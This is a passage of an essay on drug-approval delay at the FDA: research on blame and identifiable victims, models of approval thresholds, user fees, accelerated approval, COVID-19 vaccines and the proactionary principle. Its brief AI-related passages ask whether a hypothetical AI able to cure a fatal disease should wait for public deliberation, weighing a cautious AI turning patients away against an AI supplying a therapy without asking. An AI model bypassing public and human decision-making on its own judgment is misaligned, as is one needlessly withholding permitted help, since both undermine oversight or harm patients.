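Psychologists have done many experiments to show that people care more about victims they can identify, though Klein and Tabarrok cite none. The economist Thomas Schelling had already described this tendency in 1968, in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He observed that people will send money for an operation to save a particular six-year-old girl, but few are moved by the news that, without a sales tax, hospitals will deteriorate and slightly more patients will die.

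Small and Loewenstein tested this in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003). They gave participants money, took it back from some by lot, and let those who kept theirs share it with someone who had lost theirs. People gave more when their recipient had already been drawn than when the draw was still to come, although they knew nothing else about the recipient in either case. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found that people gave more than twice as much to a named African girl as to a cause described with statistics.

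Later work suggests the effect is much smaller. *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined the published experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05. The effect appeared mainly when the victim was a single child living in poverty and donors saw a photograph. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated one of the 2007 experiments with about a thousand people and found no effect.

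These experiments only weakly support the argument from blame, because they measured how much people give to strangers rather than how angry they get at officials, and none involved regulators. The anger may also have a different cause. In experiments on vaccination by Ritov and Baron (1990), many people would not give a child a vaccine that could kill, even when the disease was more likely to kill the child. They seemed to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from inaction. If that is why people blame regulators for bad drugs and forgive them for late ones, identifying the victims of delay would not remove the imbalance.

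### Reputation can favour speed

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, also thinks the FDA cares what people say about it, but he draws a different conclusion. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) models an agency that knows how much good a drug will do but has to learn how dangerous it is. The harm it has observed by time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *μt* + *σz*(*t*)

where *μ* is the drug's true danger, *z* is random noise and *σ* is the amount of noise. The longer the agency watches, the better it can distinguish danger from bad luck, though each extra month teaches it less. Meanwhile the company and any organised patients grow impatient, which makes delay politically costly.

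The agency in the model treats approval as irreversible, or reversible only at a loss. Waiting therefore has *option value*, the benefit of learning more before taking an irreversible step. The agency should approve a drug only when the payoff exceeds the sum of the expected damage to its reputation and the value of further information. Even an agency that isn't averse to risk will keep reviewing a drug for some time after it begins to look worthwhile, so a delay in approving a promising drug doesn't by itself show that the FDA is too timid.

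The model does not fully justify the agency's caution. Approval is hard to reverse partly because withdrawing a drug embarrasses the FDA, but that embarrassment does not harm patients. An agency that cares about avoiding it will wait somewhat longer than one that cares only about health.

Carpenter has also studied actual review times. After controlling for clinical factors, he found that the FDA decided faster when the media paid more attention to the disease and when the richest organisation representing its patients was wealthier. Changes in the party balance of Congress or in the presidency made no apparent difference. According to the Harvard Gazette (2002), he also found that drugs for diseases involving longer hospital stays tended to win approval sooner. He told the newspaper that market size could not explain the pattern, because if it did, the FDA would have approved Viagra many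 times faster than Gleevec, a breakthrough drug for a rare leukaemia.

These results fit Kazman's account of AIDS, which he regards as the great exception. Activists demonstrated at FDA headquarters in October 1988, and the agency widened access to experimental drugs. It had already approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 107 days. Kazman attributes the speed to the political power of gay activists and thinks patients with most other diseases would have waited far longer. Carpenter's data suggest that AIDS patients were at one end of a gradual scale. On either view, the FDA will be slowest when patients are poor, scattered or unknown to the press, and an average figure for its caution hides these differences between patients.

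Miller replied to Carpenter in *Drug Kingpin*, his review of Carpenter's later book in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He agreed that officials want esteem but argued that they earn it by refusing drugs that might do harm. He wrote that a wrongful approval can end a career, while a wrongful delay usually passes unnoticed. He also described a 1992–94 trial programme in which the FDA paid Mitre, a non-profit consultancy, to review five applications to supplement existing approvals. Mitre took two to four months over each and agreed with the FDA every time.

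Miller offered this as proof that outsiders can do the work quickly and cheaply, but it also counts a little against his theory. Mitre's reviewers had no careers at the FDA to protect, so if fear were distorting the agency's verdicts, they should sometimes have disagreed with them. But five supplements is a small sample, and fear might affect an agency's speed without changing its verdicts.

Organised patients can push the FDA to approve a drug that its own advisers oppose. *The Role of Patient Participation in Drug Approvals* (Edwards, 2017) describes the case of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a rare and fatal muscle disease. More than a thousand patients and advocates made themselves visible to the agency by coming to the advisory committee's meeting. The committee voted against approval, but the FDA approved the drug five months later, in September 2016.

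Drug companies push in the same direction. *Innovation Politics at the FDA* (Aaron, 2026) argues that the companies are so central to developing drugs that people who challenge them can be made to look like enemies of patients. Since 1992 the companies have also paid fees towards the cost of the FDA's reviews. *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* (Olson, 2002) accepts that excessive caution caused part of the earlier delay and describes the fees as an exchange of money for faster decisions. *Prescription for Error?* (Harvard Magazine, 2008) quotes Carpenter as saying that investors, financial analysts and patient groups all complain when the agency misses a deadline. The deadlines affect behaviour. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that decisions pile up just before them.

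Schmidt ran the FDA in the 1970s and Kazman was writing around 1990, so both described an agency that faced few consequences for being slow. The fees and deadlines changed that. In *The Proper Role of the FDA for the 21st Century*, Gulfo, Briggeman and Roberts (2016) nonetheless maintain that fear of blame still makes the agency too restrictive. They complain that it demands huge trials to show that patients live longer, when they think it should be enough to show that a cholesterol drug safely lowers cholesterol. As evidence that fear is the cause, they cite a statistical paper on approval thresholds and a blog post by Tabarrok about it. The statistical paper, discussed below, does not examine officials' motives.

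### What strictness buys

Defenders of strict approval reply that counting deaths during review leaves out some of the benefits of review. Doctors cannot test drugs themselves, and Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that if they lose confidence in new drugs, they will prescribe fewer of them and stick with old drugs or surgery. A more lenient agency might therefore get drugs onto the market sooner without getting them to patients sooner. This is plausible, but Carpenter was predicting how doctors would behave, and his remark included no estimate of how much a given amount of strictness increases their confidence.

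Kazman's preferred reform would keep much of this benefit. The FDA would still judge drugs, but doctors could prescribe unapproved ones with a clear warning on the label. Doctors who trusted the agency could prescribe only approved drugs, as they do now. The need for trust is therefore a good argument for having the FDA judge drugs, but a weaker argument for banning every drug it has not approved.

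A ban deters worthless drugs more than Kazman's system, which would let companies sell drugs without a favourable verdict. Under a ban, a company that expects a useless drug to fail has little reason to pay for the trials. Carpenter and Michael Ting's *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas* includes such choices, and in its model an agency's mistakes depend partly on what companies decide to submit. Strictness also deters good drugs, because proving that a drug works costs money even when it does. Critics' tallies of people who died waiting include neither effect, but anyone judging whether the FDA is too strict has to estimate both.

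### Weighing the two errors by disease

Judging whether an agency delays too much requires a standard for how much delay is right. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculate one for 25 leading causes of death in the United States. A trial can make a useless drug look effective by chance, and by convention regulators accept a 2.5 percent risk of this. Montazerhodjat and Lo ask what risk would minimise total expected harm to patients.

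Suppose *N* people have the disease, and the trial gives the drug to *n* patients and a placebo or existing treatment to another *n*. Let *c*₁ be the harm to someone who takes a useless drug with side effects, and *c*₂ the harm to someone who goes without an effective drug. Let *α* be the chance that a useless drug passes and *β* the chance that an effective one fails. If the drug is as likely to work as not, the expected harm is

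½(*Nc*₁*α* + *nc*₁) + ½(*Nc*₂*β* + *nγNc*₂).

The first bracket covers a useless drug, which harms every patient if approved and the *n* who take it in the trial either way. The second covers an effective drug, which patients lose if it is rejected and get later because of the trial. The last term is the harm from this delay. Montazerhodjat and Lo set *γ* at 0.00004, so the delay from testing the drug on 1,000 patients does 4 percent as much harm as rejecting it outright. They then find the trial size and the threshold *α* that minimize the sum.

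They take the harms from national health statistics for 2010. For each disease,

*c*₂ = (*D* + *YLD*)/(*D* + *N*)

where *D* is the number of deaths in the year and *YLD* is the years people lived with disability, weighted by how bad the disability was. The result is close to 0 for a mild disease and to 1 for one that kills nearly everybody. The same formula applied to the side effects of medical treatment gives *c*₁ = 0.07 for all drugs. The table shows some of the results.

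| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Best threshold (*α*) | Patients taking the drug in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

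The usual 2.5 percent threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five, which include breast cancer and chronic kidney disease. By the same method, conventional trials with this threshold would be right for a disease that is both mild and rare, with a severity of 0.02 to 0.04 and about 15,000 to 25,000 patients. The published version of the analysis (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat 2019, under the same title) gives similar ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

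A threshold of 27.9 percent would let through more than a quarter of the useless drugs that companies tested. If half of all candidates worked, about 22 percent of the approved drugs for pancreatic cancer would be useless. Montazerhodjat and Lo accept this because dying patients lose far more by missing a drug that works than by trying one that fails. The best threshold also depends on how likely candidates are to work. If that chance were 60 percent, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer would rise to 51.2 percent.

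The high thresholds depend on the model's generous assumption that rejecting an effective drug does as much harm as the whole disease, as if the drug would have eliminated it. Few cancer drugs do that, and the trials in the model are designed to detect quite a small effect. If a drug relieved half the burden of pancreatic cancer, the same formulas would give a threshold of about 13 percent. For a drug that relieved a tenth, the threshold would be about 3.5 percent, close to what regulators already use.

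The model also assumes that the starting odds of a drug working stay the same when the threshold changes. If useless drugs had a one-in-four chance of passing, companies would have more reason to submit them, and the odds that a given candidate worked would fall. Defenders of strictness want to deter such submissions, and including that deterrence in the model would lower the best thresholds further. The official threshold also doesn't fully describe what the FDA does. The agency has special programmes that give drugs for serious diseases faster reviews or let companies submit less direct evidence of benefit, and the approval of eteplirsen shows how much discretion it has.

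Even with these corrections, a single threshold for every disease is hard to defend, and patients with the deadliest diseases have the best claim to a looser one. But if officials were acting from fear of blame, they should be too strict everywhere, or at least never too lax, and the usual thresholds err in both directions. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace those thresholds to quality control in manufacturing, and habit seems a better explanation for them than fear. The habit persists in the agency's new guidance on Bayesian trials. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on a statistics blog, the guidance still begins its advice on trial design with calibration to the rate of wrongful approval.

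### From officials to publics

An AI that waits for public deliberation waits for citizens rather than officials at an approval agency. The officials' bias toward delay is evidence about the public only if the public shares the cause of that bias. Citizens do not share the officials' fear of losing a career, since nobody can dismiss them or summon them to a hearing for voting the wrong way.

But officials fear the public's reaction. If people are more upset by a named child than by a statistic, or judge harm from action more harshly than harm from inaction, they may bring the same feelings to a debate about a new therapy. Deliberation might correct this by making them consider the patients who are waiting. Montazerhodjat and Lo mention one encouraging case, a report by the Citizens Council of NICE, the British body that advises on which treatments the health service should provide. In their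 reading, the report recognised that the balance between the two errors is different for people with terminal illnesses. However, this was a single panel advising on general principles, and it was not considering a repugnant therapy.

The patients would also be easier to see than the victims of the drug lag were. Once an AI announces that it can cure a fatal disease, everyone with the disease knows they may die waiting for the debate to end, and they can organise as AIDS patients did. The AI could publish the number of deaths to expect from each month of debate, much as Kazman wanted somebody to do for each drug the FDA approved. Patients with a rare disease and no wealthy organisation behind them would still struggle to be heard, if Carpenter's findings about the FDA also apply to the public.

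## What happened when drug approval was speeded up

From the late 1980s the United States speeded up drug approval in two main ways, which test different parts of the critics' case. Accelerated approval let companies sell some drugs on weaker evidence, while user fees funded faster FDA review of the usual evidence. If the FDA had been demanding too much proof, accelerated approval should have brought forward many good drugs and few bad ones. If it had merely been slow, user fees should have saved lives while doing little harm.

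### AIDS and accelerated approval

Police arrested about 180 AIDS activists on 11 October 1988 at the demonstration outside FDA headquarters that Kazman described. The protesters argued that the agency was protecting dying people from side effects that most of them would gladly have risked. The FDA responded by letting doctors give more experimental drugs to seriously ill patients outside trials. In 1990 Louis Lasagna, who chaired a presidential panel on drug approval, estimated that thousands of people were dying each year because of delays to cancer and AIDS drugs.

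In 1992 the FDA created *accelerated approval*. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves an indirect measure, such as a laboratory result, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. For HIV the usual measure was the number of CD4 cells, the white blood cells that the virus destroys. A trial can detect a rise in CD4 cells within months, but it may take years to show that patients live longer.

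The Concorde trial, which reported in 1993, cast doubt on this measure. It gave AZT to some infected people before they had symptoms and to others only later. Early treatment raised CD4 counts, but those who got it did not live longer. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by former members of the protest group ACT UP, urged the FDA not to give accelerated approval to a new drug, saquinavir, without a larger trial, because its members wanted to know which drugs worked.

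The FDA approved saquinavir anyway, in December 1995, and approved two similar drugs within months. Combinations that included these drugs helped cut American AIDS deaths by nearly half between 1996 and 1997. Many more people would have died if the FDA had waited for a large survival trial. The Treatment Action Group was wrong about this class of drugs, but its request shows that some of the people who were dying wanted better evidence. This complicates the costs of delay objection, which tends to rely on the assumption that they want speed.

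### Fees in return for deadlines

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 addressed the FDA's backlog of applications by charging drug companies fees to pay for more staff. The FDA had said it had too few staff to clear the backlog, and Congress had not given it the money to hire more. Drug companies had long opposed fees because they feared the money would be spent elsewhere. They agreed once the FDA accepted target times for its decisions and Congress promised that the fees would supplement public funding, not replace it. The deal was good for the companies because the first application fees were about $100,000, while the FDA estimated that each month of delay cost a company $10 million.

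The FDA's targets for deciding on a drug later became six months for important drugs and ten months for most others. The FDA can meet a target by refusing a drug, and the standard of proof stayed the same.

Approval times fell quickly, from an average of about 31 months in the eight years before the act to about 21 months from 1993 to 1996. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. Over the act's first eight years, the FDA used the money to increase its reviewing staff by 77 percent. Companies also sent in better applications. The agency returned 34 badly prepared or incomplete applications in 1993, but only six in 1996.

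The drug lag then reversed. Companies launched 44 new drugs first in the United States between 1982 and 1992, and 156 between 1993 and 2003. In a 2012 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues compared regulators' reviews from 2001 to 2010. The median total review took 322 days at the FDA and 366 at its European counterpart. Of 190 drugs that both had approved, 121 reached the American market first. Faster review was only one reason, since high drug prices also make the United States an attractive place to launch.

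These figures support half of the critics' case. Much of the old delay was time applications spent waiting for a reviewer, when nobody was learning anything about the drug, so the FDA could cut it without lowering its standards. The figures provide much less evidence about whether the standards were too high, which was Peltzman's complaint about the 1962 amendments.

### Life-years gained and lost

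*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) compared the benefits of faster reviews with the harm from unsafe drugs. Using data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals, it estimated that the act had benefited companies by $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers by $7 billion to $20 billion. It estimated that the total, $14 billion to $31 billion, was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Against this, it estimated that drugs companies later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. The paper called this an extreme upper limit because the calculation assumed that the act was responsible for every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

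The losses in this comparison are estimates of life actually lost, while the gains are sums of money, including company profits, converted to life-years at $100,000 each. Counting only the consumers' share reduces the gain to between 70,000 and 200,000 life-years. That still exceeds the upper limit on the losses, so the conclusion would hold if the limit were right.

Philipson and colleagues' estimate of deaths was probably far too low because of one drug, Merck's painkiller Vioxx. Vioxx went on sale in 1999 for arthritis, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it caused heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues attributed 1,349 deaths to it, using reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA. Most side effects are never reported this way, and the FDA warns against using the reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs.

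David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, and colleagues made a very different estimate in 2005. They compared heart attacks among Californian patients taking Vioxx and those taking other painkillers, then applied the difference to national prescriptions. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease and expected 44 percent to be fatal, which implies roughly 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. At 16.2 years per death, the figure Philipson and colleagues used, Vioxx caused the loss of between 630,000 and a million life-years, at least twice the highest estimate of what the user fee act had gained.

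Another FDA official, Sandra Kweder, objected that these deaths were the output of a mathematical model, not real deaths. The range is wide, but even a quarter of the lower figure would exceed the low estimate of the act's benefits. It would also match the 10,000 casualties per decade that Gieringer had taken as the most that the FDA's strictness could have prevented. He based his calculation on past disasters, but a dangerous drug that millions of people take can do more harm than all of them.

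It is harder to say whether the user fee act was to blame for Vioxx. The FDA reviewed the drug in about six months. If the review had taken as long as the average before 1992, it would have continued into 2001. By then a large trial had found about four times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller, so a slower review might have caught the danger. But Merck argued that naproxen had protected the other patients, and the FDA, which had the results, left Vioxx on sale and strengthened its label only in 2002. The agency might therefore have approved the drug even with this evidence, and at least part of the harm came from slowness after approval.

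### Approvals just before the deadline

Vioxx was a single case, and critics of the deadlines wanted to know whether speed had made drugs more dangerous in general. In March 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14 percent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind the FDA requires on a label.

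The FDA said the data contained errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. In the corrected figures, the rates were 15 percent among 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent among 226 others, or about 13 drugs against 11. The gap is too large to dismiss as chance, but with so few cases it depends heavily on how the researchers classify a handful of drugs.

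Carpenter and colleagues re-examined the question in 2012, using more years of data and more kinds of safety problem, and found the link again. They suggested that when reviewers run out of time, they skimp on the last stages of the work, such as writing the label and planning how to manage the drug's risks. *Time Enough for Safety*, a rebuttal by FDA staff members Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, argues that the 2012 article contains clear errors and omits obvious alternative explanations. When the three corrected the data and allowed for these explanations, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since the three worked for the FDA and Carpenter's team had already published its result.

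The same pattern could appear even if deadlines did no harm. Reviewers finish simple applications early and take until the deadline over difficult ones, so the drugs they approve at the last moment may have been riskier from the start.

Even if the effect is real, it would not show that fast reviews are dangerous. A drug approved just before a ten-month deadline has had a longer review than one approved after six months. If short reviews were the problem, the drugs approved fastest should be the worst. Carpenter and colleagues instead describe the danger of rushing to finish a review before its deadline, which an agency could reduce by allowing a short extension. They acknowledge that deadlines could do more good than harm overall.

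Their account of the FDA's incentives is more useful here. A missed deadline is easy to observe and quickly brings a penalty, while the damage from a poor decision may take years to emerge and may be impossible to measure. Officials who fear a penalty for lateness may therefore neglect aspects of a review other than its speed.

### How often companies confirmed the benefit

Accelerated approval is a harder test than user fees because it requires less evidence before a drug goes on sale. *Timeliness of Postmarket Studies for New Pharmaceuticals Approved Between 2009 and 2012* (Wallach, Egilman and colleagues, 2018) describes it as part of a broader shift towards evaluating drugs throughout their life instead of mainly before sale. This approach works only if the evaluations after approval are carried out.

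FDA staff reviewed the scheme's first 25 years of use for cancer drugs, which account for most of its recent use. Of 93 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2017, companies had confirmed the benefit of 51, typically after about three and a half years. Five had left the market, and results for the rest were still pending. The agency regarded this as a success.

Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard physician who studies drug regulation, and two colleagues used a stricter standard in 2024. They followed 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017 for at least five years to see whether patients lived longer or better. Patients did in 20 cases and did not in 19, and the other seven had no result yet. The FDA had still given 29 of the 46 full approval, in some cases based on a second trial in which the drug again improved only an indirect measure.

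A drug can be worth having even if a trial fails to show that patients live longer, since the trial may be too small or patients in the comparison group may switch to the drug. Still, 19 failures out of 39 results is a high rate. Accelerated approval looks lax rather than overly cautious when even Montazerhodjat and Lo's lenient threshold for pancreatic cancer would leave only about 22 percent of approved drugs useless.

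Withdrawing a drug has also been slow. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. A large trial in 2019 found that it did not work, but the FDA removed it only in 2023, after its manufacturer had contested the decision. Critics of drug lag multiply the months of delay by the lives lost per month, but people rarely do the same calculation for the four years in which doctors went on prescribing Makena after it had failed the trial. In late 2022 Congress gave the FDA a quicker procedure for withdrawing drugs and the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

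The most disputed accelerated approval is aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two identical trials in 2019 when an interim analysis predicted failure. A later analysis with more data found that a high dose had slowed patients' decline by 22 percent in one trial but not in the other. None of the FDA's outside advisers voted that this was adequate evidence of effectiveness. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug anyway because it removed amyloid, the protein that builds up in patients' brains, and gave Biogen about nine years to confirm a benefit. Three advisers resigned. In the trials, scans had shown brain swelling or bleeding in about four in ten patients on the high dose, mostly without symptoms.

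Supporters of the approval reasonably pointed out that Alzheimer's patients had no treatment that slowed the disease, and that many would not live to see another trial. Results for a similar drug, lecanemab, later gave their argument some support. Lecanemab also removed amyloid, and in a confirmatory trial it slowed decline by 27 percent, a modest effect but enough for full approval in 2023. Amyloid removal therefore had some value as a measure, although a drug that achieved it would not necessarily make a difference that patients noticed.

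Few patients took aducanumab, however. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for it outside clinical trials because the evidence was weak, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 without finishing its confirmatory trial. Carpenter's warning about lenient approval concerned wary doctors, but wary insurers also limit a drug's use.

### COVID-19 vaccines

The FDA reviewed the COVID-19 vaccines very quickly, at a time when delay was very harmful. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020 and finished a first trial batch by 7 February, when the United States had twelve known cases. In March, experts called it optimistic to expect a vaccine within twelve to eighteen months. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

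Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, estimates what a six-month delay would cost. Let *E* be people's exposure to the virus, *t* the health cost of each unit of exposure, and *U*(*E*) the value of the activities that expose them, such as work and school. Society's net benefit is then

*U*(*E*) − *tE*.

A vaccine lowers *t*. The simplest way to value it is to hold behaviour constant and count the deaths it prevents. Mulligan assumes 500,000 American deaths a year without a vaccine and a vaccine that prevents 90 percent of them. He values each death at $2.1 million, much less than the usual American figure, because most victims were old or ill and had fewer healthy years left. Six months of delay then costs

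½ × 500,000 × 0.9 × $2.1 million ≈ $0.47 trillion.

But once a vaccine makes exposure less dangerous, people resume activities they had given up, so deaths fall by less than the trials would suggest. Mulligan's second method adds the value of these activities to that of the smaller reduction in deaths. He had earlier estimated that six months without any non-essential activity would cost $4.3 trillion and reduce private production by 25.4 percent. If a vaccine restored 5 percent of production, he counts a proportionate share of that cost, about $0.85 trillion, as a benefit. The table gives his lowest, middle and highest results.

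| Production the vaccine restores | Deaths it prevents | Lost activity ($ trillion) | Lost lives ($ trillion) | Total ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33% | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 67% | 1.70 | 0.35 | 2.05 |

Deaths make up at most a quarter of the total. Kazman and Gieringer counted only deaths, so they may have missed most of the harm from delay when a disease disrupts the lives of people who never catch it. Few diseases do this on the scale of COVID-19, so the result does not apply to ordinary drugs.

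The six months are an illustration, not an estimate of how long the FDA held the vaccines back. Pfizer applied on 20 November and received authorisation three weeks later. Trials took up most of the year, and ending them sooner would have meant accepting weaker evidence. Mulligan also assumes that delaying approval delays manufacturing and distribution by the same amount, which is doubtful here because the government had paid companies to start manufacturing before approval. Supply limited vaccination for months afterwards, and authorising the vaccines three weeks earlier would not have made the later doses arrive three weeks earlier.

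Mulligan's most original argument is that a regulator should not compare a vaccine with doing nothing, because people waiting for a vaccine try other ways to avoid infection. The FDA does not regulate these alternatives, which need no proof of safety or effectiveness. School districts closed schools, and many would not reopen them until teachers had been vaccinated. Twenty percent of adults skipped or delayed treatment for serious health problems. Shops could sell thermometers to detect a fever, but nobody could sell a more accurate COVID-19 test without the FDA's permission.

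Some of his examples are weaker than others. He thinks school closures did little to prevent infection, but this relies partly on his own research, and the districts chose the closures themselves. He also cites the painkiller OxyContin, which became harder to crush and inject in 2010, after which many users moved to heroin and illegal fentanyl. But that was a change to a product already on sale rather than a delay. Still, he is right that the harm from delay depends on what people would do instead, and is greater if they turn to something dangerous. In the therapy case, patients whom a cautious AI turns away might go to an unlicensed clinic. The harm would be smaller if they had an adequate older treatment, as they might.

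### Trust as a reason to wait

Defenders of waiting can point to the same vaccines. In October 2020 the FDA told manufacturers it expected them to follow at least half the participants in a trial for two months after their last dose. White House officials objected to the rule, which made authorisation before the November election almost impossible. The agency wanted to detect side effects and to help people trust the vaccine enough to take it.

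It had reason to worry. In a Pew Research Center survey in May 2020, 72 percent of Americans said they would definitely or probably get a vaccine. By September, when many suspected that politicians were rushing the process, only 51 percent said so. In late November, after the first trial results and with the two-month rule in force, the figure had risen to 60 percent.

Mulligan's figures allow a rough comparison between deaths from delay and deaths from lost trust. He assumes that full vaccination would prevent 450,000 deaths a year, so a one-month delay would result in 37,500 deaths. If a hasty authorisation deterred an additional tenth of the population from vaccination for a year, about 45,000 people would die, slightly more than the month saved would have spared. Nobody knows how many people an earlier authorisation would have deterred, and the recovery in November may have been due more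 to the good results than to the rule. Mulligan acknowledges that a faster approval could damage the FDA's reputation, but adds that institutions such as school districts can also damage theirs by resorting to poor substitutes during the delay.

This kind of trust gives the FDA a practical reason to wait, since patients benefit only from drugs they are willing to take. An AI would have the same reason if supplying one treatment without asking made people distrust all its treatments. The legitimacy of a public decision would matter even if nobody's trust were at stake.

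### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA, then under Commissioner Marty Makary, announced its most ambitious attempt yet to speed up drug review. Companies whose products served certain national priorities, such as addressing a public health crisis, lowering prices or manufacturing domestically, could receive a voucher for a review of one to two months instead of ten to twelve. Becker's Hospital Review's *5 updates on FDA’s expedited drug review activity* reports that the first approval under the program, on 9 December, was for Augmentin XR, an antibiotic the FDA had first approved in 2002.

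BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reports that by about March 2026 the agency had approved four products under the scheme, all within two months, and rejected one. One of the four was a drug combination for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, that had reduced deaths by 54 percent in a large trial. Months of waiting would have been hard to justify for those patients. But at least three of the four were new doses, uses or versions of drugs already on the market, whose risks doctors knew fairly well. The scheme therefore provides little evidence about reviewing an entirely new drug in two months. The risks of a new drug can take years to become clear, as with Vioxx, which was on sale for five years before its withdrawal.

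Critics focused on who made the decisions. Representative Jake Auchincloss complained to the FDA that the scheme was "shrouded in secrecy" and that the agency's political leaders had made almost all the decisions under it. BioSpace also quotes Kinnari Patel of the RTW Institute, a think tank, who liked the idea of quick reviews but said companies could not tell how the commissioner's office chose the winners. These complaints are about legitimacy and would apply even if all four approvals were correct.

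The FDA also changed the evidence it asks for, loosening some requirements and tightening others. In February 2026 Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's vaccine centre, announced that one convincing trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough for a new drug, instead of the traditional two. Congress had permitted this since 1997, and the agency had often done it for cancer and rare diseases. They had also proposed a route by which treatments tailored to very rare genetic conditions could be approved after success in a few patients. But in May 2025 they had announced that they would want new placebo-controlled trials before approving COVID-19 vaccines for healthy people under 65. In early 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine, then reversed that decision after President Trump had reportedly spoken to Makary.

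McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reports that the agency had issued 22 vouchers by the time Makary left in May 2026 and has issued none since, although the health department says the pilot continues. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reports that the FDA also seems to have stopped publishing the letters telling companies why it rejected their drugs. Those letters give outsiders a rare chance to check whether a refusal was wrongful delay. The vouchers stalled within a year, once the commissioner who created them had left, whereas the user fee programme has lasted more than thirty years because Congress wrote it into law and companies and patient groups had bargained over its terms.

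## The proactionary principle and the burden of proof

Kazman and the other critics of slow drug approval attacked one agency, and the philosopher Max More extended their complaint to restrictions on technology in general in *The Proactionary Principle*, which cites Kazman in a footnote. More was a leading member of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist group that hoped technology would free people from ageing and other biological limits. In 2004 the Institute held a conference, the Vital Progress Summit, whose speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey. The participants criticised the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules that permit or require restricting an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. More based his alternative on their discussions, and Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) was quoting it by May.

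### More's rules and how they changed

More's first version had seven rules, of which five matter here:

- Freedom to innovate is valuable, so whoever proposes a restriction has to prove the case for it.
- Risks from nature count the same as risks from technology.
- A restriction needs a harm that is both severe and reasonably probable, and it should be proportionate to that harm.
- Known dangers take precedence over hypothetical ones, a rule More later called triage.
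- Anyone assessing a restriction should estimate what people would lose by abandoning the technology, and the risks of what they would use instead.

In the therapy case these rules favour the patients, because their disease is natural and known to be fatal, while the harm from supplying a repugnant therapy is hard to specify. The rule about lost opportunities needs adjusting for a delay, however, since people who wait three years for a therapy lose only three years of its benefits rather than all of them, as they would if it were abandoned.

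More revised the text twice in 2005. The 2004 version had asked decision-makers to take account of lost opportunities. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), dated July, makes the much stronger demand that they count these "as fully as direct effects". It adds that the process should be open to everyone affected and that decision-makers should set a time to reconsider. In November, More (2005) circulated another draft, which folded triage into a general rule about priorities and added a rule about respecting people's different values.

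The rules sometimes conflict. A technology with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people would kill a thousand on average. Under one of More's rules, regulators should prefer the measure with the highest expected value, which might mean banning the technology. But his rule on proportionality seems to forbid a ban because the probability is so low. Econlib (2007), an economics site, praised the principle for taking opportunity cost into account. A reader replied that More's rules about priorities are safe only if they apply when other things are equal.

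### Three claims in one principle

More's principle combines three claims:

1. Decision-makers should count the benefits that people lose through a restriction.
2. They should give those lost benefits the same weight as harms.
3. Whoever wants the restriction should bear the burden of proof.

It is hard to deny that lost benefits matter, and many supporters of precaution agree. When the European Commission adopted the precautionary principle in 2000, it told officials to examine the benefits and costs of both acting and failing to act.

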